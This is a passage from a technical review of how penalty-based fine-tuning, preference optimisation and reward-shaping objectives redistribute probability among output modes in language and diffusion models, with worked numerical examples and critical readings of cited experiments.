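Wang attributes the gap to the fine-tuned network rather than the numerical solver, because the boundary stayed the same with anywhere from 25 to 400 sampling steps. The evidence for this attribution is mixed. It comes from eight other arrangements of modes, where incomplete training let the model keep its coverage at a lower $\beta$ than the exact optimum did. On alanine dipeptide the error went in the opposite direction, and the cause of this difference is still unknown.

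According to the paper, the network had two layers and was fine-tuned for 1,000 steps, and a larger network with longer training might close the gap. When the modes were well separated, the two designs reached their boundaries at the same or nearly the same $\beta$. The reward also pulled everything towards one chosen mode, so even ideal training would have collapsed at a low enough $\beta$. A penalty on one mode, with equal rewards elsewhere, has no such boundary at the exact optimum. The experiment did not test whether overlap between modes would create one in training.

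## Where the probability goes when a model is trained on negative examples

The algorithms described so far train a model towards a target distribution, even if some of them miss it. Developers often take the simpler approach of collecting bad outputs and lowering their probability. Unlike an objective built around the filtered distribution, this approach doesn't specify what should replace the bad outputs. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, points to such penalties in machine unlearning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. The arithmetic of the model's last layer largely determines which outputs gain the probability that the bad ones lose.

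### The softmax update

The last layer of a language model computes a number, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The derivative of $\log p_y$ is $1-p_y$ with respect to its own logit and $-p_j$ with respect to any other. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\log p_y$ therefore makes these changes:

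$$z_y\to z_y-\eta(1-p_y),\qquad z_j\to z_j+\eta\,p_j\quad(j\neq y).$$

Training on a negative example lowers the penalised output's logit and raises the others, with larger increases for outputs that are already more likely. The ratio of the probabilities of any two unpenalised outputs $i$ and $j$ is therefore multiplied by $e^{\eta(p_i-p_j)}$. If only the penalised logit changed, all the other probabilities would grow by the same factor, as in the filtered distribution.

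The table applies this step to the four-mode example with $\eta=1$, treating each mode as a single token and penalising B each time.

| | A | B (unwanted) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Change in logit, first step | +0.4 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| After one step | 0.542 | 0.135 | 0.222 | 0.100 |
| After three steps | 0.792 | 0.009 | 0.146 | 0.052 |
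| After five steps | 0.946 | 0.0003 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Filtered distribution | 0.571 | 0 | 0.286 | 0.143 |

In the first step, B loses 0.165 of probability, and A receives 86% of it. A, C and D are equally good, but the ratio of A to C rises from 2 to 2.44 and the ratio of A to D from 4 to 5.4. If the probability B lost had been shared among them in proportion to their original probabilities, A would have 0.494, C 0.247 and D 0.124. After five steps, the penalty on B has also removed most of the probability of C and D.

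Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* that a single penalty step always lowers the entropy of the remaining tokens' relative shares, and that a stronger step lowers it further, unless those tokens all started out equally likely. In the example, the entropy over A, C and D falls from 0.956 to 0.892 nats in the first step. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) has a related result for a model that divides nearly all its probability among a few tokens. When one of them is penalized, most of the probability it loses goes to the others in that group, and very little to the rest of the vocabulary.

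On-policy training changes the speed of this process but not its direction. The model is penalized only when it samples B, so the average update is the one above multiplied by B's current probability. With very small steps, the ratio of A to C reaches about 6.4 by the time B has fallen to 0.01, whether the examples of B come from the current model or from a fixed file. On-policy updates fade as B disappears, while updates from a fixed file continue. A KL penalty counteracts the drift, since the optimum of the KL-penalized objective keeps the ratio at 2.

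### Training only on wrong answers

A well-known experiment seems to contradict this arithmetic. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split reinforcement learning on mathematics problems into two methods. Positive sample reinforcement trains only on the model's correct answers, with a reward of +1, while negative sample reinforcement trains only on its wrong answers, with a reward of −1. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, sampling eight answers per problem and using no KL penalty in either method.

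The main measure was pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and two sets of competition problems.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
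| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

Training on wrong answers alone improved single-attempt accuracy almost as much as GRPO did, without lowering accuracy at 256 attempts. Training on correct answers alone made the model less accurate at 256 attempts than the untrained model on all three sets. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain from 46.7% to 53.3% means two more problems solved. On the MATH test set, the entropy of the model's token choices stayed close to its original level under negative training and dropped quickly under positive training.

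Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the softmax gradient. Because a penalty raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities, Zhu and colleagues conclude that it preserves the model's prior preferences. It preserves the order of those preferences but exaggerates them. Logits are logarithmic, so a larger increase in a likelier token's logit raises its probability relative to the others, as the change in the probability ratio from 2 to 2.44 shows.

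The two printed objectives differ only by a constant, because one maximises the probability of a correct answer, the other minimises the probability of a wrong one, and the two probabilities add up to one. Their average updates are therefore identical, apart from effects of answer length and of the clipping rule in the training code, so the advantage of negative training over positive training must come from something else. The two methods differ in how noisy their updates are. Negative training makes almost no updates on a problem the model nearly always solves, whereas positive training still reinforces whichever correct answers turned up in the batch. These positive updates cancel on average, but a correct approach can still lose probability by chance, as it can under repeated reweighting.

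When the model almost never solves a problem, negative training keeps lowering the probability of whichever wrong answers it samples, but correct answers have too little probability to gain much from this. This may contribute to the noticeable decline in performance that Zhu and colleagues report after hundreds of gradient steps. Adding correct answers back into training at a tenth of their normal weight prevented the decline, and the model scored 76.6 on MATH with one attempt and 96.7 with 256 attempts.

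Pass@k is also a weak test of coverage. *BroRL* (2025) gives the formula for a single problem,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-Q)^k,$$

where $Q$ is the total probability of all correct answers. If A, C and D are three correct approaches, the score is the same for a model that uses all of them as for one that puts everything on A. A high score at $k=256$ does show that correct answers have not become extremely rare, since a problem with $Q=0.01$ passes 92% of the time and one with $Q=0.001$ only 23%. Entropy does not settle the matter either, because it also counts variety among the wrong answers.

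Yeo and colleagues came closer to measuring the wanted modes directly. They sorted 32 correct answers to each of 27 problems by solution strategy. Qwen3-4B-Base used an average of 1.86 strategies per problem before fine-tuning and 1.74 after GRPO. After training with their own method, which moves penalties towards tokens the model was confident about, it used 2.42. They did not include purely negative training in this comparison, so whether it keeps the correct strategies in their original proportions remains untested.

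### The squeezing effect

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It is usually off-policy, meaning that the pairs come from a fixed dataset and the model might never have written either answer. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that during off-policy DPO the probability of nearly every answer they tracked fell, including the preferred ones.

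Their explanation, which they call the squeezing effect, follows from the softmax update. A penalty step multiplies the probability of each unpenalised token by $e^{\eta p_j}$, and renormalising then divides everything by the average multiplier. A token gains only if its own multiplier is above that average. The most likely alternative always gains, because it has the largest multiplier of all. For a small step, the condition for any other token to gain is

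$$p_j>\sum_{k\neq y}p_k^2-p_y(1-p_y).$$

The threshold on the right depends on how likely the penalised token was. When B has probability 0.30 and A, C and D split the rest in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, the threshold is exactly zero, so all three wanted modes gain. D starts to lose probability when B is below 0.2, and C when B is below 0.1. Below 0.1, A gains probability from C and D as well as from B.

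Suppose B's probability has already fallen to 0.001 and the other modes are still in their original proportions. One more step with $\eta=1$ changes A from 0.571 to 0.650, C from 0.285 to 0.244 and D from 0.143 to 0.106. B loses less than 0.001, while C and D together lose 0.078, about 100 times as much. This happens because the penalised logit still falls by nearly the full $\eta$ and the other logits still rise, but B has almost no probability left to lose.

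Ren and Sutherland tested where the probability goes using a classifier with 50 classes that put most of its probability on classes 5 to 11. Penalising class 11, the most likely, moved its probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the unlikely classes almost unchanged. Penalising class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, sharply raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of all the others, including 6, 9 and 10. When the initial distribution was nearly flat, the lost probability spread evenly across the other classes.

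Ren and Sutherland then looked for the missing probability in language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. At each position along a preferred answer, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token. During eight epochs of DPO, the sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 on average, while the tracked answers became less likely. The most likely tokens do not necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration of probability on these tokens is one reason models repeat phrases after preference training.

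### How likely the penalised samples are

Both findings fit the same formula, but they differ in how likely the penalised output is under the current model. Zhu and colleagues penalised answers the model had just generated, which consist mostly of tokens to which it gave high probability. Ren and Sutherland studied answers from a dataset, many of which had almost no probability under the model. In on-policy training, a B with a probability of 0.001 appears in one sample out of 1,000 on average, so the destructive step above is rare, whereas training on a fixed dataset can apply it in every batch.

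The two papers are closer than their gradient formulas make them look. Zhu and colleagues' formula has an extra factor, the penalised token's own probability, which would make penalties on unlikely tokens negligible. However, their training loss divides by the token's probability at sampling time, so the factor cancels at the start of each batch and an unlikely token receives the full penalty. The other tokens are protected only because unlikely tokens are rarely sampled. This protection is incomplete for long answers. If 1% of the probability at each position belongs to unlikely tokens, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens contains about ten of them. The clipping rule also limits the penalty by stopping it once a token's probability has fallen by 20% since sampling.

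Ren and Sutherland also tested the role of likelihood directly. Before DPO, they trained one model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, which made the rejected ones likely, and a second model on the preferred answers only. During DPO, the other answers lost probability more slowly in the first model. The judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, both slightly favoured the second model's answers before DPO. After four epochs of DPO, GPT-3.5 preferred the first model's answers in 69% of comparisons and Claude 3 Haiku in 60%. These win rates measure answer quality rather than how many kinds of answer remained, but they support the diagnosis.

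*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, also traces the squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO reduces the weight of pairs that the model already separates well, but often by too little to prevent the damage. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead attributes the squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where penalties make errors grow fastest, and proposes an optimiser that avoids them.

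Penalties can also make a distribution more even. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) found that single updates of similar strength could raise or lower entropy, depending on the model's current distribution. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) describes both effects for a method that penalises the 20% of sampled tokens with the lowest probability. Where many continuations are plausible, a penalty on an unlikely token moves probability to the likely ones. A penalty on one of the likely tokens spreads its probability among its close competitors and barely affects the unlikely ones. This suggests penalising an unwanted mode while it is common and stopping once it is rare.

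### Spillover through shared parameters

The softmax update above assumes that each logit can change independently. In a neural network the logits depend on the same weights, so changing one output also changes others. Ren and Sutherland measure this coupling with a matrix called the neural tangent kernel, which compares the gradients of two outputs with respect to the weights. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on one output has a similar effect on the other. For example, training a network to label an image as a 4 also slightly raises the probability it assigns to the label 4 for images of a 9.

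A penalty therefore also lowers the probability of wanted outputs that resemble the unwanted ones. Suppose that in the four-mode example the network represents B and D similarly, so that half of any direct change to B's logit is also added to D's, and vice versa. In the first step, D's logit then changes by $0.1-0.35=-0.25$ instead of rising by 0.1. D's probability falls from 0.100 to 0.072, although the training data contain no penalty on D, and A's rises to 0.555.

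Ren and Sutherland observed such spillover during DPO by tracking rewritten versions of the training answers. Rewritten versions of rejected answers lost probability faster than those of preferred answers, although neither group was used in training. Squeezing alone would not explain this difference. The coupling is useful when it spreads a penalty from a few samples to the rest of an unwanted mode, but the network may group answers differently from how the developer would. In a related test with ordinary fine-tuning, the models treated all answers written by ChatGPT as very similar, even when their meanings differed greatly. A penalty on bad answers in one style could therefore also suppress good answers in that style.

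Training on negative examples can have the opposite effect to the one the developer wants. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports an experiment in which training a language model on preference pairs to refuse unsafe requests moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. The paper distinguishes this from harmless cases, in which a preferred answer loses probability to another answer with the same meaning. A developer who tracked only the gap between preferred and rejected answers could not tell the two cases apart.

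In reasoning models, right and wrong answers often share many steps, so penalizing every token of a wrong answer also penalizes steps that could have led to a right one. The softmax update scales the penalty on each token by $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.99 therefore receives only 1% of the full penalty, while less likely tokens receive more. When Yeo and colleagues restarted wrong answers by Qwen3-8B-Base from different points, 3.2% of restarts from confident passages led to a correct answer, compared with 15.9% from uncertain passages.

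They then varied which tokens in a wrong answer received most of the penalty. With correct answers treated in the ordinary way, average pass@32 on six mathematics benchmarks was 59.5 when the penalty fell mainly on confident tokens, 52.2 when it was uniform and 52.6 when it fell mainly on uncertain tokens. Penalising mainly confident tokens also beat a uniform penalty under the two other treatments of correct answers they tried. Penalising mainly uncertain tokens was clearly worse than a uniform penalty under only one of the three treatments, so the benefit of penalising confident mistakes is better established than the harm of penalising uncertain steps. The softmax update may explain the benefit. When one token holds nearly all the probability, its alternatives are so unlikely that $e^{\eta(p_i-p_j)}$ is close to 1 for any two of them, $i$ and $j$, so penalising that token raises them almost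 in proportion to their existing probabilities.

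## Objectives designed to remove some modes and keep the rest

Under a plain penalty on B, the softmax update determines which outputs gain B's probability, and A usually gains most of it. Other training objectives specify how the wanted modes should share the probability. Some are designed to keep the reference model's proportions, which gives A, C and D probabilities of 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143. Others are designed to make the wanted modes equally likely, at one third each.

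The equal split is further from the reference model than the filtered distribution is (a reverse KL divergence of 0.511 nats, compared with 0.357). Equal shares suit a search for candidate drugs, while the original proportions suit a model of wildlife photographs, where it may be correct for a rare animal to appear rarely.

### Keeping the original proportions

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* trains a language model directly towards the filtered distribution, which gives answer $y$ the probability $p(y)$. At each step, the current model $\pi$ generates answers, and each answer receives the reward

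$$\min\left(\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha}-1,\;10\right).$$

A wrong answer always receives −1, because its target probability is zero. A correct answer receives a positive reward if the model produces it less often than its target probability, and a negative reward if more often. An ordinary answer checker gives every correct answer the same reward, however often the model produces it.

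The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls the strength of this correction. Suppose a tuned model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.01, 0.30 and 0.09, so D has lost some of its share. The rewards are then as follows.

| $\alpha$ | A | B (unwanted) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.048 | −1 | −0.048 | +0.587 |
| 0.5 | −0.024 | −1 | −0.024 | +0.260 |
| 0.999 | −0.00005 | −1 | −0.00005 | +0.0005 |

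Each value of $\alpha$ gives a different α-divergence, a measure of distance from the target. These range from the forward KL divergence at $\alpha=0$ to the reverse KL divergence at $\alpha=1$. The reverse KL divergence from the filtered distribution is infinite for any model with some leakage, so in practice $\alpha$ stays below 1.

An appendix to the paper divides the α-divergence into a charge for leakage $\ell$ and a charge for wrong proportions, much like the two-part split of the KL divergence:

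$$D_\alpha(\pi,p)=\frac{1-(1-\ell)^\alpha}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}+(1-\ell)^\alpha D_\alpha(\pi_W,p).$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the penalty for leakage grows without limit, while the penalty for wrong proportions stays finite. At $\alpha=0.5$, a model with 3% leakage and perfect proportions has a divergence of 0.06 from the target, while a model with 1% leakage and nearly everything on A (0.98, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005) has a divergence of 0.75. Above an $\alpha$ of about 0.96, the nearly collapsed model has the lower divergence.

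The paper tests the method on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. The reference model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, with 7 billion parameters, and the test set had 200 problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one attempt and with 256. It also gives the entropy of the premises (the known results that the proofs use) as a measure of variety.

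| Training | 1 attempt | 256 attempts | Premise entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| Filtered target, $\alpha=0.25$ | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| Filtered target, $\alpha=0.96$ | 69.6 | 86.0 | 3.16 |
| Filtered target, $\alpha=0.999$ | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

With 256 attempts, the model trained at $\alpha=0.25$ solved 15 more problems than the one trained with GRPO, and four more than the untrained model. However, it kept its coverage partly because training removed few wrong answers. Their share fell only from 44.7% to 38.0%, whereas it fell to 28.3% at $\alpha=0.999$. The target, the filtered distribution, would contain no wrong answers to any problem the reference model can solve, so all these models ended far from it. GRPO with a KL penalty also ended far from its own optimum,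 and its results were close to those at $\alpha=0.25$. The low-$\alpha$ results therefore don't show how much of the benefit came from the new objective and how much from staying near the reference model.

The result at $\alpha=0.96$ is better evidence for the method. That model nearly matched GRPO with one attempt and solved ten more problems with 256. But the best value of $\alpha$ is uncertain, because the neighbouring settings of 0.95 and 0.97 scored 84.5 and 81.5 with 256 attempts. The paper also does not establish whether $\alpha$ matters because it changes the course of training or because it changes the best distribution the network can represent. All the evidence comes from one task and one reference model.

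Huang and colleagues preserve the proportions in a different way. An ordinary KL penalty charges the model for any change from the reference, including the intended removal of B. Their conditional KL penalty applies only to changes among acceptable outputs, so the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_W\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref},W}).$$

If all acceptable outputs receive the same reward, the optimum is the filtered distribution at any positive $\beta$, because removing B no longer adds to the penalty. With the ordinary penalty at $\beta=0.5$, B would still have probability 0.055 in the four-mode example.

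To estimate the penalty, the algorithm samples a group of answers and, for each correct one, calculates the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the reference model. It then subtracts the average of these logarithms, so the penalty is zero if all correct answers have become more probable by the same factor. Wrong answers receive no KL penalty. In the model with probabilities of 0.60, 0.01, 0.30 and 0.09, A and C are each 1.5 times as probable as under the reference model, and D is 0.9 times as probable. On average, A and C then receive a penalty of $0.046\beta$ and D a bonus of $0.464\beta$.

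Huang and colleagues designed this penalty to counter the drift that sampling noise causes, which also occurs under repeated reweighting. They analysed a model that trains repeatedly on its own samples with a reward of 1 for every sample. The average update is zero, but random variation still lowers the expected entropy if the shape of the entropy function meets a certain condition. Giving every sample a reward of −1 has the same effect.

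In tests with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH dataset, a conditional penalty with a weight of 1 preserved the distribution of correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 0.3, and achieved higher accuracy. Without any penalty, the model did better on problems similar to the training set but collapsed on a harder set, Apex 2025. The conditional penalty did not preserve the distribution perfectly, which Huang and colleagues attribute to answers affecting one another through the network's shared weights.

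The method needs a reward that labels each output as acceptable or not, and at least two acceptable outputs in a group. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, only 19% of groups of eight answers contain two or more correct ones, so the protection is weakest on hard problems.

### Making the wanted modes equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues obtain equal probabilities by changing only the rewards in the training algorithm. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), uses the log-ratio formula to calculate the bonus that would make a rare output as probable as a common one.

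The developer first sets a threshold $\tau$ above which an output counts as good. In each batch, the algorithm finds the good output with the highest probability under the reference model and calls it the anchor, $z$. It then replaces the reward of every good output $y$ with

$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Outputs below the threshold keep their original rewards, and training continues with the usual KL penalty.

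In the four-mode example at $\beta=0.1$, the anchor is A, which keeps its reward of 0. C receives a bonus of $0.1\ln 2\approx0.069$ and D one of $0.1\ln 4\approx0.139$, while B stays at −1. The tilted distribution then gives A, C and D one third each and B about 0.00001. Differences in the original rewards of good outputs no longer matter, because each output's bonus is added to the anchor's reward. A developer can therefore lower $\beta$ to suppress B further without moving the optimum towards the highest-scoring wanted mode.

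MARA equalises the probabilities of individual outputs, however, and a mode usually contains many outputs. Suppose A consists of 1,000 equally likely wordings and D of 10. Under the reference model, A is four times as probable as D. Once every wording has the same probability, A is 100 times as probable as D, so MARA has made the imbalance between the modes worse.

The simplest test avoids this problem because it has only two valid answers. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to generate a random integer that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer, across several values of $\beta$ and random seeds. Most collapsed to 1, which the reference model already favoured. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced the two numbers about equally often.

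Both answers earn the same reward, so the optimum of the ordinary objective keeps them in the same proportions as in the reference model. Drift during training must therefore have contributed to these collapses. MARA changes the optimum, but its bonus for the rarer answer may also have counteracted the drift.

In the chat experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on prompts from real conversations, and a reward model scored its answers. The table gives results on a separate set of prompts, with ten answers per prompt. RLOO is the algorithm that GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to.

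| Training | Reward from a second model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA made wording more varied, but it did not improve variety of meaning over GRPO or RLOO. On this measure, the average distance between the answers' embeddings, every trained model scored below the untrained one. The average number of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25 for each model, so only the forward-KL version showed a clear increase. GX-Chen and colleagues say on their project page that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality, which is true of some of these measures but not of variety in meaning.

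In drug design, MARA found more distinct high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, a standard reinforcement-learning method for generating molecules, with 6,834 versus 6,569 on one task and 5,635 versus 5,433 on another. These gains of about 4% were not consistent. Across two tasks, two score thresholds and three values of a training setting called sigma, MARA found more molecules in nine of the twelve comparisons and fewer in three. Measures of structural variety were mixed, with little sign that the molecules came from more chemical families. The number of well-separated groups of molecules fell from 67 to 59 on the first task and rose from 35 to 36 on the second.

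Sinha and colleagues instead change how often each outcome influences training. They show that gradient ascent on expected reward, for a softmax over outcomes, changes the ratio of two outcomes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the current average reward. The probability $p_i$ appears because a common outcome occurs in more samples and so contributes to more updates. In the four-mode example, this is why A pulls ahead of C and D while training removes B.

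The formula supports a weaker claim than Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable even with equal rewards. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the $a_i$ are zero, so the average update is zero and only random drift remains. In the four-mode example, the ratio of A to C grows as long as any B remains, but more and more slowly. Once A dominates, reducing B by a further factor of 100 raises that ratio about tenfold. A KL penalty also counteracts this growth.

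Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the sampled group. A common outcome still occurs more often but earns less each time, so the two effects cancel. Without a KL penalty, training settles where

$$p_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}.$$

Rewards of 1 for A, C and D and 0 for B therefore give each wanted mode a probability of one third and B a probability of zero. Unlike in the tilted distribution, adding a constant to every reward changes these probabilities. Adding 1, for example, would give each wanted mode 2/7 and B 1/7.

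On the two-dimensional grid where GRPO had favoured one of four equally good regions, inverse probability scaling covered all four and reduced the distance from the target from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 regions, the distance fell by only 29%, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

Language models showed larger gains on HypoSpace, a benchmark where the task is to give as many valid explanations of the same observations as possible. The share of valid explanations recovered rose from 16% to 44% in causal inference, from 32% to 90% in reconstructing three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% in Boolean logic. The method was sensitive to its settings. In causal inference, the share was only 18% with groups of four samples, and between 26% and 35% with groups of 32, depending on the algorithm's lower limit on estimated frequencies.

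One of the drug-design results probably overstates the benefit because its baseline seems unusually weak. Sinha and colleagues report 1,478 high-scoring molecules on a task where REINVENT found about one in 5,000 evaluations. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT with the same reward design and score threshold, it found its first 100 such molecules within about 1,400 evaluations.

Counting repeats does not work for images or other continuous outputs, because two samples are almost never identical. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, instead divide each reward by a measure of how many other samples in the group lie nearby. They tested this on a navigation task whose reward had four equal Gaussian peaks. GRPO ended with all its probability at one peak, while the new method gave the four peaks probabilities of 0.254, 0.252, 0.258 and 0.236. The new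 method's average reward was lower (4.59, compared with 6.96 for GRPO), partly because GRPO concentrated its samples tightly around the top of its peak.

The developer must choose a distance threshold below which two samples count as neighbours. If the threshold is very small, no sample has neighbours and the rewards do not change. If it is very large, every reward shrinks by the same factor, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the effect. A useful threshold is roughly the size of a mode, so the method needs a representation of the outputs in which distance reflects the differences that matter.

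### Setting the proportions directly

A developer who already knows the desired proportions can make them a constraint. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* looks for a model whose outputs fall into given classes at given rates while staying as close as possible to the reference in reverse KL divergence. If the only constraint in the four-mode example is a probability of 0.01 for B, the solution is A 0.566, C 0.283 and D 0.141. This is the tilted distribution for a penalty of 3.75 on B at $\beta=1$, but the algorithm finds the penalty, so the developer doesn't have to choose it. By adding constraints for A, C and D, the developer could also set equal shares or any other proportions.

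The paper proposes two algorithms. One estimates the required rewards from samples of the reference model and then uses ordinary KL-regularised fine-tuning. The other minimises the squared gap between the current and target rates, plus a KL penalty. In simulations, the second handled up to 1,000 constraints, while the first usually had no solution with more than 30. Both need a classifier for the modes, the target rates and a model whose output probabilities are easy to compute.

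In one simulation, the goal was to halve the probability of one mode in a Gaussian mixture, a mild form of suppression. With batches of 100 samples, both algorithms removed 80 to 90% of the error when the mode started at probability 0.01, and about half when it started at 0.001. At 0.001, the mode appears in only about one batch in ten.

In the larger tests, fine-tuning changed the proportions but had side effects. An image model asked for wildlife produced lions 36% of the time and foxes or wolves less than 7% of the time. The second algorithm brought the output closer to equal shares of six animals, reducing the total variation distance from 0.306 to 0.101, but a standard measure of distance from real photographs rose from 15.9 to 21.0. About 8% of the new images showed animals outside the wildlife class, and some blended two animals together. The first algorithm stayed close to the reference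 model but did not correct the imbalance.

In one test, a language model was trained to balance the gender of characters in children's stories for a list of professions. The balance improved for four of the six professions left out of training and worsened for the other two. Constraining the proportions on some prompts therefore does not guarantee the same proportions on others.

### Wrong labels and rare wanted modes

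All these objectives depend on labels that separate good outputs from bad ones, but labeling errors affect the objectives differently. The table gives the ideal results in the four-mode example, first with perfect labels and then with the earlier classifier that misses 1% of B. It treats the missed outputs as one additional outcome with a reference probability of 0.003.

| Objective | A, C and D with perfect labels | Leakage with perfect labels | Leakage if the classifier misses 1% of B |
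|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered target | 0.571, 0.286, 0.143 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Conditional KL penalty | 0.571, 0.286, 0.143 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Calibration, with B set to 0.01 | 0.566, 0.283, 0.141 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| MARA, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.333 each | 0.00001 | 0.25 |
| Inverse probability scaling, rewards 1 and 0 | 0.333 each | 0 | 0.25 |

If the classifier misses a rare unwanted output, the objectives that keep the original proportions also keep that output rare, but MARA and inverse probability scaling make it as common as every other output labelled good. The figure of 0.25 depends on how many distinct outputs the classifier misses, but rare mistakes become more common whatever that number is. The Lean experiments could not reveal this weakness, because a proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof. A classifier of forbidden images makes more errors, so aiming for equal coverage is riskier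 there. The opposite mistake, labelling D as B, makes all five objectives suppress D.

Rare wanted modes are another problem because the algorithms in these experiments trained on samples from the current model. If D's probability has fallen to 0.001, only 1.6% of 16-sample groups contain it. When D does appear, inverse probability scaling estimates its frequency as at least 1/16, about 62 times its true probability, and therefore gives it too small a boost. The filtered-target method limits the reward for any correct answer to 10, and the conditional KL penalty cannot act on a mode that is missing from the group. These objectives therefore protect a reasonably common wanted mode better than they restore one that has almost disappeared.

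## Suppressing a mode while sampling, without retraining

A developer can also keep a model from producing an unwanted mode without changing its weights. The simplest way is to check each finished output and draw again whenever it belongs to B. This gives the filtered distribution exactly, but it discards many samples when B is common. Guidance instead changes the sampling steps of a diffusion or flow model so that fewer samples end up in B. It targets the tilted distribution, as reward fine-tuning does, and an exact formula gives the change each step needs. Practical methods approximate that formula, sometimes so poorly that the samples follow a different distribution.

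### The exact correction

A half-finished sample can still turn into many different outputs. Let $X_t$ be the reference model's sample at time $t$, from pure noise at $t=0$ to the finished output $X_1$. If the current sample is $x$, the expected exponentiated reward is

$$h_t(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[\exp(R(X_1)/\beta)\mid X_t=x\big].$$

Exact guidance pushes the sample in the direction that increases $\log h_t$ fastest. With the memoryless noise schedule, Dandapanthula and Boffi write the guided path as

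$$\frac{dx}{dt}=v(x,t)+\frac{1-t}{t}\,\nabla\log h_t(x).$$

At each time $t$, the guided samples then follow the reference distribution at $t$, multiplied by $h_t$ and renormalised. At $t=1$ the sample is the final output, so $h_1(x)=\exp(R(x)/\beta)$ and the guided samples follow the tilted distribution.

For a penalty on one mode the formula becomes simpler. Let $p_t(B\mid x)$ be the probability that the reference model would turn $x$ into a B. If B has reward $-\Delta$ and everything else has reward 0, then

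$$h_t(x)=1-(1-e^{-\Delta/\beta})\,p_t(B\mid x).$$

The reward jumps at the edge of B, but this probability changes smoothly with $x$, so the correction can steer a sample away from B while the sample is still mostly noise.

Computing $h_t$ is difficult because it averages over every output that $x$ could become, and each of those outputs takes a further sampling run. The sampler would have to repeat this at every step. Dandapanthula and Boffi also cite proofs that exact tilting is NP-hard for some quadratic rewards, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

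### Why fixed-strength negative prompting fails

Many image generators accept a negative prompt, a description of what the picture should not contain. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* that the generators' text encoders handle negation poorly. Asking Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for a gentleman "without a mustache" almost guarantees a mustache. Putting "a mustache" in a separate negative prompt avoids the problem by steering the image away from that description.

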